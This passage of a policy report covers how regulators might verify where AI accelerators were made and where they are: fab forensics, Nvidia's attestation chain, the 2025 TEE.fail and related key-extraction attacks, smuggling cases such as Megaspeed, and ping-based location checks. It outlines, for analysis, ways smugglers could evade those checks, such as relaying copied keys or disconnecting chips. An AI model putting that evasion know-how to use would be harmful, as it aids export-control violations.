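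Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that the administration had declined to enforce the foundry rule, but the May 2025 announcement concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, and the doubt about foundries was a side effect. BIS had also amended the foundry rule in April 2026 to extend the deadline for designers, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the rule was no longer in force. Still, an extended deadline is not a clear statement that the worldwide requirement applies, and a company facing prosecution could have argued that it does not.

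BIS settled the question with a new regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption for foundries, as Morrison Foerster explains. It also narrows the ways a chip from an unapproved designer can escape the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

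The change has already affected companies outside the accelerator business. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported that BIS had sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies in third countries. South Korean manufacturers feared losing business. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) said that TSMC had reportedly done so because foundries could no longer rely on a customer's own specifications. The 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old, and designers use them for phones, televisions and cars. BIS chose process generation as the criterion because a foundry can verify it immediately, but this also restricts many chips with no connection to AI.

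### Reading the factory from electrical measurements

A regulator would prefer a test that leaves the chip intact. Several research groups have tried to identify a factory from a chip's electrical behaviour. No two factories produce exactly the same transistors and wires, even from the same layout, because their machines and settings differ slightly. These differences change the resistance of a wire or the speed of a circuit.

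Chips from the same factory also differ from each other, which makes it harder to identify where a chip was made. Suppose a circuit runs slightly faster on average in chips from one fab than in chips from another, and the gap between the averages equals one standard deviation of the speeds within each fab. A tester who sets the cutoff halfway between the averages will misclassify about 31% of chips. Combining 16 independent measurements that each separate the fabs equally well increases the gap by the square root of 16, to four standard deviations, and reduces the error to about 2%. Real measurements are seldom fully independent, so the gain is usually smaller.

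Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, built a chip to test this. *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*, by Helinski, Cole and colleagues, describes 512 small test circuits on each chip, including resistors, capacitors and ring oscillators, which are loops of simple circuits that switch on and off at a speed set by the transistors and wires. Two fabs made the chips on a 350-nanometre process dating from 1995. One supplied a single lot of 80 and the other two lots of 40. One chip was defective, which left 159.

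Using measurements from only one type of circuit, the team misclassified about 4% of chips on average with the best type, a capacitor, and about 46% with the worst, which is barely better than chance. The team then trained a machine-learning program on the combined measurements and tested it on chips held back from training. The program assigned 157 of 159 chips (98.7%) to the correct fab.

The same method also told apart the two lots from the second fab with up to 98.8% accuracy, which weakens the main result. Since the first fab supplied only one lot, the program may have learned to recognise that lot rather than the fab, and it might have misclassified another lot from the same fab. Helinski and colleagues acknowledged that with only three lots, their results could be due to chance and might not carry over to other processes. They also pointed out that distinguishing two known fabs is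 easier than identifying the source of an unknown chip.

One set of ring oscillators would take up less than 1% of a 7 by 7 millimetre die. The full series of tests took about 13 minutes per chip at a controlled room temperature, since heat and voltage also affect the readings. But the designer has to include the circuits from the start, so this method cannot help with a chip already on sale.

Ahmadi, Bidmeshki and colleagues (2016), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Fab-of-origin Attestation*, used no special circuits, only electrical measurements from a real product, a 65-nanometre radio chip that Texas Instruments had made in two of its fabs. Earlier methods had looked for characteristics of a fab that would appear in any design, but this team trained a program to recognise how one design turned out in the approved fab and to reject chips that did not fit. They reported that it worked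 on two large sets of industrial data. The approach suits a buyer who knows which fab should have made a chip and does not need to identify the actual source of a bad one. It requires a new model for each product, based on trustworthy measurements from the approved fab.

Memory chips allow a different test, which identifies the manufacturer from read errors. DRAM needs a short time to open a row of cells before reading them. Talukder, Menon and colleagues (2019), in *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory*, shortened this time below the manufacturer's specification, which caused errors. The pattern of errors depends on the memory's architecture, layout and manufacturing process. The team trained a program on these patterns and reported that it reliably identified modules from Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. They also checked that the method worked despite changes in temperature and voltage.

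In their scheme, the manufacturer or another trusted party would train the model on modules known to be authentic and then publish it. Buyers could then test their own memory without knowing anything about its design. The method identifies the company and product but not the fab. Talukder and colleagues assumed that fabs working from the same layout would follow similar rules and produce similar chips, so a Samsung module made in China would ideally test as identical to the same product made in South Korea.

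### Why these methods do not yet work on accelerators

No published study has identified the fab of a leading-edge accelerator from its electrical behaviour. The experiments used much older processes or ordinary memory modules, and it isn't clear whether a leading-edge chip would be easier or harder to identify. Helinski and colleagues expected newer processes to have more variation, which would leave more to measure, but also fewer suppliers of manufacturing equipment, which would make the fabs more alike.

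Customs officers may want to know whether a die came from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan or in Arizona, since China's tariff can depend on the answer. Telling these fabs apart is much harder than telling TSMC from SMIC. TSMC has a strong incentive to make the same process give the same results at both sites, because customers want interchangeable chips. To find any remaining differences, a laboratory would need many accelerators of known origin from each site, from several production lots. Only TSMC and its customers could certify where those samples came from, so the test would depend on the records it was supposed to check. The laboratory would also need new samples whenever TSMC adjusted its process.

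Modern processors contain many circuits for monitoring speed and temperature, but an outsider generally cannot read the raw values without the manufacturer's test software. Firmware also changes the voltage and clock speed during operation, which would disguise small differences between factories. The DRAM method would be similarly difficult to use with HBM, because the memory controller sits inside the accelerator and the accelerator's owner cannot normally alter the timing. Nvidia or Huawei could provide a special test mode, but the inspector would then have to trust that it reported accurate values.

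Even a test as accurate as Sandia's would produce many false alarms on a large shipment. If 50 of 10,000 accelerators came from the wrong fab, a test that is right 98.7% of the time for both kinds would correctly flag about 49 of the 50, but it would also flag about 129 of the 9,950 legitimate ones. Nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false. A customs office could use such a test to decide which units' production records to demand, but it would need other evidence before seizing anything.

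## Chip identity and remote attestation

An accelerator's secret key gives customers a more practical way to identify a unit, over a network and without opening it.

The method depends on public-key cryptography. Each chip has a private key, which should never leave it, and a matching public key that anyone may know. The chip uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that signature but should not be able to produce one.

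### Fused keys and physical unclonable functions

Manufacturers usually give a chip its identity by burning a private key into fuses, microscopic elements on the die that can be set only once. Nvidia does this for every H100, the data-centre GPU it introduced in 2022, and keeps the matching public key so that it can issue a certificate. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the surrounding server cannot read the fused key in the newer Blackwell GPUs.

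The fuses in AMD's server processors hold secret values instead of a signing key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, explains that the processor computes the signing key from those values and its firmware version. Two processors running identical firmware still have different keys.

Fuses keep their settings when the power is off, so a well-equipped laboratory might be able to read a key stored in them from the silicon. A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives the key from random manufacturing differences between the chip's transistors, so the key doesn't have to be stored. One common kind uses SRAM cells, each of which settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Slight imbalances between a cell's transistors make most cells settle the same way every time, and the pattern differs even between neighbouring dies on a wafer.

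The pattern isn't perfectly stable. If each of 256 cells has a 5% chance of settling differently from the first reading, a later reading of the same chip would differ in about 13 cells on average, while another chip would differ in about 128, so the two are easy to tell apart. But a cryptographic key has to be exact, and the chance that all 256 cells repeat is only about two in a million. The factory therefore computes error-correction data from the first reading, and the chip uses it to recover the same key each time. Designers use more cells than the key has bits, because the correction data reveals part of the pattern.

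With a physical unclonable function (PUF), no technician has to write the key, and the chip holds no key while switched off. But someone at the factory must still record the chip's public key and certify it. If that person certified the key of a different device, the certificate would look just as valid.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies a related idea to GPUs already on sale, identifying each card by small differences in its timing. A customer renting a card can do this without an Nvidia key or special access. The method could reveal that a cloud company had swapped one card for another, but it could not show who made either card without a factory record.

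### From the device key to Nvidia's root

A signature from an unknown key proves little, since a counterfeiter can generate keys too. A certificate gives the verifier evidence that the key belongs to a chip Nvidia made. It is a short file, signed by its issuer, that contains a public key and describes the key's holder. The issuer's key has its own certificate, and the chain continues up to a root certificate that the verifier already trusts.

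In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed this chain for the H100 and found five certificates. They relied partly on patents and intercepted driver traffic because Nvidia publishes few details.

| Certificate | Key it certifies | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia's top-level key, which signs its own certificate | The verifier's own copy |
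| Model | Nvidia's key for one GPU model | Nvidia's driver |
| Provisioner | The key Nvidia uses to certify individual chips | Nvidia's driver |
| Device identity | The fused key of one GPU | The GPU |
| Attestation | A key the GPU derives for its current firmware | The GPU |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it because someone who had altered the driver could supply a false root with a complete false chain beneath it.

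Using several keys limits the damage if one leaks. AMD's chain has three levels. The company keeps its root key in dedicated security hardware and uses it only to sign the key one level down. If that lower key leaked, AMD could replace it without requiring every verifier to trust a new root.

The GPU derives its attestation key from two things:

attestation key = *f*(fused secret, hash of the firmware)

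A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. Altered firmware would therefore produce a different attestation key, even on the same chip. An industry standard called DICE describes this way of deriving keys, and several of Nvidia's other components follow it.

A buyer who distrusts Nvidia cannot simply replace it as the authority at the top of the certificate chain. Some Nvidia systems contain external roots of trust, which are separate security chips that attest to other components, and Nvidia supports only its own attestation certificates on them (Nvidia, 2026). Its BlueField-3 network processor, however, has spare slots for a customer's certificates, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. A government could use such a slot to mark units it had inspected, but the key would still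 be in hardware that Nvidia designed.

### One attestation, step by step

Nvidia developed GPU attestation for confidential computing, which lets customers use a rented server without exposing their data to the company that runs it. The CPU isolates the customer's program in a section of the server called a confidential virtual machine and encrypts that section's memory. Before the program sends data to the GPU, it must check that the GPU is genuine.

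The verifier and the device communicate through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry group DMTF. SPDM defines requests for a device's certificates and measurements, and the format of the replies. The verifier has to decide which certificates to trust and which measurements to accept, so a Chinese manufacturer could use SPDM with its own root certificate.

Gu and colleagues described the sequence for the H100, and Nvidia describes the same main checks for Blackwell.

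1. The GPU starts from code in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. This code checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the next. As it starts, the GPU also stores hashes of its firmware and important settings. These hashes are called measurements.
2. The driver in the virtual machine opens an SPDM session with the GPU. They agree on a secret, from which they derive keys to encrypt everything that passes between them.
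3. The verifier obtains the certificate chain and checks every signature up to its own copy of the root. It also asks Nvidia's revocation service whether the company has cancelled any of the certificates.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The GPU puts the nonce and 64 measurement records into a report and signs it with the attestation key.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. If someone had recorded an old report and sent it again, the nonce would be wrong.
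7. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values, the hashes it should find if the firmware and settings are as Nvidia intended. Nvidia publishes one signed file for each version of the driver and another for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The verifier checks the signatures on these files and compares the values with those in the report.
8. If everything matches, the customer can release secrets to the server, such as the key that decrypts an AI model.

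Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the result of each check separately, so a customer can see which one failed. The list also records whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled.

Nvidia recommends its online verification service but also lets customers run the checks themselves, for example at a site with no internet connection. An offline verifier may use an outdated list of revoked certificates. Using another company's service doesn't necessarily reduce dependence on Nvidia. Intel's service checks Intel processors but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and it returns no result if Nvidia's service is down.

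The CPU needs checking too, because the virtual machine runs on it. On Blackwell, the verifier examines signed reports from both the GPU and the Intel or AMD CPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain validates, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Larger machines have more chips to attest. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and Nvidia says its confidential computing covers the whole rack. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) included an Nvidia talk on attesting all of these processors and the switches between them as one system. The talk also covered out-of-band attestation, in which requests bypass the server's main processor. This would suit an operator who wants to check a fleet of machines without interrupting customers.

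### Caliptra, an open root of trust

SPDM is a public standard, but Nvidia keeps secret most of the firmware and circuitry that produce a GPU's answers. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two processors on the H100 generates the report, because Nvidia named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They judged that the distinction does not affect security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

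Caliptra is a more open root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022 for any company to build into its processors. The project publishes both the circuit description and the firmware. Like Nvidia's own design, Caliptra measures firmware, derives keys from a fused secret and signs the measurements. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that researchers have recommended Caliptra and a similar design, OpenTitan, for security processors that rival states could both inspect.

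Caliptra also offers some protection against someone at the factory who steals a chip's secret. After delivery, the owner can add random bits to the chip, which combines them with the factory secret to derive a second identity. A technician who had copied only the factory secret could not reproduce the second identity. The owner still has to trust that the chip was genuine when it arrived.

Anyone can search the published design for mistakes or backdoors. But a chipmaker could change the design before using it or connect it badly to the rest of the processor, and nobody can tell from the published files what a fab put into a particular die.

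### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that someone with a key certified by Nvidia signed the verifier's nonce together with measurements that match Nvidia's reference values. If nobody has copied the key, the signer was a genuine Nvidia GPU that had started with firmware Nvidia approved. Nvidia claims more broadly that attestation confirms systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended."

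The measurements cannot support that claim for the circuitry, because they are hashes of firmware and settings, which a hardware Trojan does not change. A Trojan in the root of trust could also make the chip sign whatever measurements the attacker wanted. The attestation report also contains no physical evidence of which fab made the die. Nvidia could add the fab's name to each certificate, but this would be another manufacturing record that the buyer had to take on trust.

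An attestation report also cannot show that Nvidia is honest, because the company writes the firmware, signs it and publishes the reference values. If Nvidia put a backdoor into an official release, the hash of that release would be on the approved list and every GPU running it would pass. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) presents attestation as a way to confirm that hardware vendors "did the right thing." Attestation can confirm that the GPU is running what Nvidia approved, but not that Nvidia was right to approve it. Firmware with an accidental, undiscovered flaw would also pass, because it matches its reference values.

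Nvidia could reduce this dependence by publishing the firmware's source code and instructions for building an identical file. Outsiders could then read the code, build the file and check that its hash matched the one on Nvidia's list. Most of the relevant firmware is still closed-source.

Even within the firmware and settings, a GPU has far too many changing values to measure them all, so Nvidia selects the ones that matter most for security. Customers typically run the check once, when a program starts, so a valid report doesn't rule out a later attack. The report also doesn't show where the GPU is or what its user is computing.

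A failed report does not necessarily mean tampering. Nvidia can permanently switch off faulty memory channels in some H100-generation GPUs so that customers don't have to return them. This changes the measurements, and Nvidia warned that drivers older than version 550.127.05 did not recognise the repair, so genuine GPUs failed attestation. A regulator who treated every failure as tampering would have wrongly accused the owners of these GPUs.

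A GPU whose certificate has been revoked fails attestation, but it can still run with confidential computing switched off, which is how it normally operates. Revocation therefore matters only to customers who require a valid attestation report.

### The attacks of 2025

Everything above assumes that the signing keys stay secret, and researchers have shown that they sometimes don't. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a team that used software alone to extract the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's Milan server processors. The team could then forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chips. The flaw that first let them in has since been patched, but updates can't change the secrets already copied, because they are fused into the chips.

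In 2025, academic teams used physical access to defeat the protections of commercial server processors. Intel (2025) acknowledged two such attacks: WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. SecurityWeek reported that both could expose Intel attestation keys but worked only on machines with an older type of memory. In October, a third attack, TEE.fail, succeeded on current machines.

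Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, obtained attestation keys from Intel processors that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report for software that has no protection. The team reports that its equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier researchers had estimated about $170,000 for a comparable set-up.

TEE.fail had different results against Intel, AMD and Nvidia, although Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) described it as defeating the latest protections "from all three chipmakers." On AMD's newest processors, the team recovered a key belonging to a program inside a confidential virtual machine, not AMD's own attestation key. The team did not need a key from an Nvidia GPU, because they presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own while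 their work ran unprotected.

The Nvidia result exposes a gap in the sequence. The GPU's signature shows that a genuine GPU responded to the nonce, but not that this GPU is attached to the computer that relayed the response. The customer relies on the CPU's report to confirm that connection, and the team could forge that report.

Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise to resist physical attacks of this kind. Intel said the new research, *TEE.fail* (2025), did not change its position. Intel declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for the two earlier attacks. It pointed out that a memory-integrity feature in its newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but TEE.fail affects those same generations. Neither company planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail, according to SC Media.

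Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur set out Nvidia's position, which excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but includes basic ones. One of Nvidia's listed goals is that nobody should learn anything by tapping the server's memory connections. TEE.fail is hard to call sophisticated, because hobbyists can afford it. However, the memory belongs to the CPU, so Nvidia cannot fix the weakness by changing its GPUs.

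As of 2026, no update had fixed the problem. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption of current processors through an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some services that rely on attestation have begun to check that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only individual processors on an approved list. The list works only if those processors have always been in safe hands, because someone who once had physical access could have extracted the key.

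These measures suit a bank that rents from a large cloud company, because the cloud company guards the building. They don't help a regulator who distrusts the data centre's owner, since the owner may have the chips for years. This matters for proposals to have accelerators report how much computing they do or where they are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists resistance to physical tampering, possibly by states, among the problems such proposals still have to solve. Ansari argues that regulators should aim for a chip that shows evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals, rather than demand one that nobody can break into.

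### The move to post-quantum signatures

The H100's identity key uses elliptic-curve cryptography, and Nvidia (2025) lists only one signature type for its network devices, based on the elliptic curve P-384. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key, which is in every certificate. Anyone who calculated Nvidia's private root key this way could certify any device as an Nvidia GPU.

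In 2024 NIST published ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The National Security Agency wants the strongest version of ML-DSA in the government's most sensitive systems and requires most new equipment for them to comply from January 2027. Among the standards behind attestation, version 1.4 of SPDM, published in 2025, supports ML-DSA, and the second version of Caliptra includes circuitry for it. Nvidia's documentation for its network devices still lists SPDM 1.1.

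The new signatures are much larger. A P-384 signature is 96 bytes, and a public key is about the same. In the strongest version of ML-DSA, a signature is 4,627 bytes and a public key is 2,592. A GPU report with its five certificates involves six signatures and five public keys, so their total size would grow from about 1 kilobyte to about 41. A server can easily handle this, but it is a burden for security controllers with little memory.

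Chips already in use are harder to convert. The read-only boot code checks firmware with the signature method its designers built in, and Nvidia has certified the fused key as an elliptic-curve key. New firmware could create an ML-DSA key, but the old key would have to sign it. Nvidia would therefore need to certify the new keys while the old ones were still secure. Even then, anyone who could forge Nvidia's signature on firmware could load an altered version onto an old chip and misuse the chip's new key.

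Old attestation reports will be of little use to a future forger, because each is tied to a nonce that no verifier will send again. The encrypted traffic between the CPU and GPU is more vulnerable. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the two sides agree on their session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, whose usual forms quantum computers also threaten. An eavesdropper could record the exchange and the encrypted data now, then recover the key and decrypt the data once a suitable quantum computer exists.

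## Checking where a chip is after it has been sold

Attestation does not show where a chip is. To find smuggled chips, BIS has relied on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from companies and visits to foreign buyers. These methods have led to prosecutions, but many chips still reach China. American lawmakers now want regular checks on where exported accelerators are.

### Estimates of smuggling

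Tavenner reports an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips directly. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, two American research organisations, used these cases to model the total. Their estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. For example, if the known schemes involved 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 if investigators had missed half of all smuggling, and 500,000 if they had missed 90%.

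AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a New York Times report that a market vendor in Shenzhen arranged a single shipment worth more than $100 million. Other chips arrive in smaller lots. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the American non-profit C4ADS, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips. It found purchases by universities and shipments routed through Southeast Asia.

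Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites an August 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had hidden location trackers in shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China. A tracker can reveal a smuggling route, but investigators must choose the right shipment in advance, and the tracker stops being useful once someone finds it or moves the servers without it.

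### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, a newly formed Singaporean company took over Megaspeed, which became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after that. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, takes this chronology from the New York Times and adds that Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Megaspeed then signed up the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer and raised billions of dollars. Its suppliers needed no licence because it was nominally Singaporean.

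Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire thinks one of those customers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, but American rules do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

In December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Shuwei Shao. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) identifies Shao as the head of a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors accuse Shao of conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

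Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, days before the news of the indictment. He said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first public acknowledgement of smuggling, which he had long denied. Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres.

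In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and he argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. Senators also questioned him about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He said he had never given her confidential information. He did not answer the question of how many chips had been diverted, which McGuire considered the most important of the hearings.

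A location check could have exposed any servers that left Megaspeed's data centres for China. The company's reluctance to show its chips would also have counted as a failed check, months or years before the indictment. But the check would not have revealed who controlled Megaspeed, and chips that stayed in Southeast Asia would have passed even if Alibaba was using all of them.

In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The BIS regulation of November 2026 deals with this kind of remote use separately. According to McGuire, exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to those three countries or to Indonesia or Brazil, and Chinese companies may no longer rent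 large quantities of chips they are barred from buying.

### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification sets an upper limit on the distance between a chip and a server whose position is known. It relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond (a thousandth of a second). The signal has to go out and back, so if a reply arrives after *t* milliseconds,

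maximum distance = 200*t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km

The check uses the chip's secret key, much as attestation does.

1. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The server repeats the exchange several times and keeps the fastest reply, because congestion on the network can only add time.

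Suppose a company has registered a GPU at a data centre in Singapore, and a server in the city receives a valid reply from it after 5 milliseconds. The GPU must then be within 500 km of the server. That radius includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, but no part of China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, even over a straight fibre.

Radio signals and light in newer hollow-core fibres travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than light in ordinary fibre. A cautious verifier would therefore multiply the reply time by 150 instead of 100.

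| Chip's true location | Distance from Singapore server | Fastest reply by ordinary fibre | Fastest reply by radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,400 km | 14 ms | 9.3 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms | 25 ms |

An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than these limits allow. The owner can therefore make a GPU look farther away than it is, but not closer, so a smuggler cannot make a GPU in Shenzhen look as close as one in Singapore. Putting a relay computer in Singapore doesn't help, because the relay cannot sign the nonce itself and has to forward it to Shenzhen and wait for the signature.

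A slow reply, however, proves very little about where a chip is. Cables rarely run straight and routers add delays, so an honest owner with a poor connection may fail the test. The chip also needs time to compute its signature. If signing took 10 milliseconds, the server could tell only that a chip in the next room was within about 1,000 km. Engineers could avoid this problem by having the chip and the server agree on a shared secret beforehand, so that the timed reply needs only a quick calculation.

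Servers in several cities can narrow down the chip's location, since it must lie inside the circle around each server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a briefing based on interviews with academics, cites 2022 research with a median error under 100 km. An error that small requires estimating distance from typical network speeds, and an owner could distort the estimate by adding delays. Only the upper limits on distance are reliable if the owner is dishonest, although unusual delays would be a reason to investigate.

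*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for enforcing export controls. The paper estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The chips in the Shenzhen shipment alone were worth a hundred times as much.

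### Ways around the check

Reply times are harder to use near China's borders. Nanning, a city in southern China, is about 320 km from Hanoi, so a 5-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would be consistent with a GPU in either city. To rule out Nanning, the server would need a reply in under 3.2 milliseconds, or about 2.1 if the signal might have travelled by radio. A data centre in Hanoi with a good connection could easily reply that fast, but one several hundred kilometres to the south would need a server closer to it.

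The method depends on the key staying inside the chip. If a smuggler copied the key into a small computer in Singapore and sent the GPU to Shenzhen, the computer would answer quickly and correctly every time. TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel processors, not from an Nvidia GPU, but smugglers would have months to work on the chips and plenty to gain. The key must also be on the same die as the processor, or a smuggler could leave the component that holds it in Singapore and ship the rest.

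The TEE.fail attack that uses another GPU's attestation would not work against location checks, because the location server checks for the key of one particular GPU. A smuggler therefore could not pass off a GPU still in Singapore as one that had left.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, so that a stolen key would no longer be enough to impersonate it. The prototype recognised previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A national system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips, even as they aged. It would also have to stop a smuggler from recording a GPU's characteristics and imitating them.

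The easiest way to evade a location check is to disconnect the chip so that it sends no reply. Its owner could then claim that it had broken down, was in storage or was on a network with no outside connection. Some owners would be telling the truth, since military agencies and banks often isolate their computers. Regulators would have to decide how long a chip could go without replying before someone went to look for it. Quarterly checks would also leave smugglers plenty of time, since a chip could be on a plane the day after it replied.

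### The CSET comparison

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways to check where chips are. Feldgoise described the results to Tavenner. The team looked at five kinds of method:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site;
- mail-in inspections, in which owners send in chips;
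- video inspections;
- inventory management tools, which keep track of a company's equipment;
- geolocation mechanisms, which use GPS, the chip's place in a computer network, or ping times.

The team judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Video, for example, is hard to secure because an owner could stage a scene for the camera or generate the footage with AI, a risk Avellar discusses in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

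To compare the two remaining methods, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. In every scenario, ping-based checks were expected to detect at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

This result is plausible because software can check every connected chip, while inspectors can usually check only a sample. If 50 of a data centre's 10,000 GPUs were missing and an inspector asked to see 100 chosen at random, the inspector would have only about a 40% chance of picking at least one missing GPU. An automatic system could challenge all 10,000 within minutes at almost no extra cost. But nobody has run such a system on a large scale against determined smugglers, so the simulations depend on assumptions about how often smugglers would defeat it.

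Feldgoise acknowledged that ping-based checks have serious limitations. He said they would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. The team recommended that BIS at first allow any method that meets the four criteria, and that it supplement these methods with physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results. An on-site inspector could check whether an unresponsive GPU was really broken, and could have a working one sign a nonce.

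Inspectors are scarce, however. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. A ping-based system could help BIS choose which sites to visit, but it would also produce false alarms. If BIS monitored a million chips and 1% failed the check each month for innocent reasons, it would have to resolve 10,000 cases a month. It would have to rely on the chips' owners for most of the explanations.

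### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers can use to prove the identity and location of their GPUs. Its records support BIS audits. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang began testifying to Congress, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" outside the United States (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*). Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, as Megaspeed's was. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

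Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but the estimated number of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 is more than four times that. The new requirement will extend the tool's coverage, but Stanciuc's account mentions only neoclouds, so a university or manufacturer that buys its own servers may not have to use it. Smugglers will not install it in China either. The tool is mainly useful for showing gaps, such as when a company has bought 10,000 GPUs but can account for only 8,000.

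Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it would be checking customers whose orders it wants to keep. McGuire saw the Megaspeed affair as evidence of the risks of "outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies." BIS could check the results if it received the raw signed replies and timings as well as Nvidia's conclusions.

### The Chip Security Act

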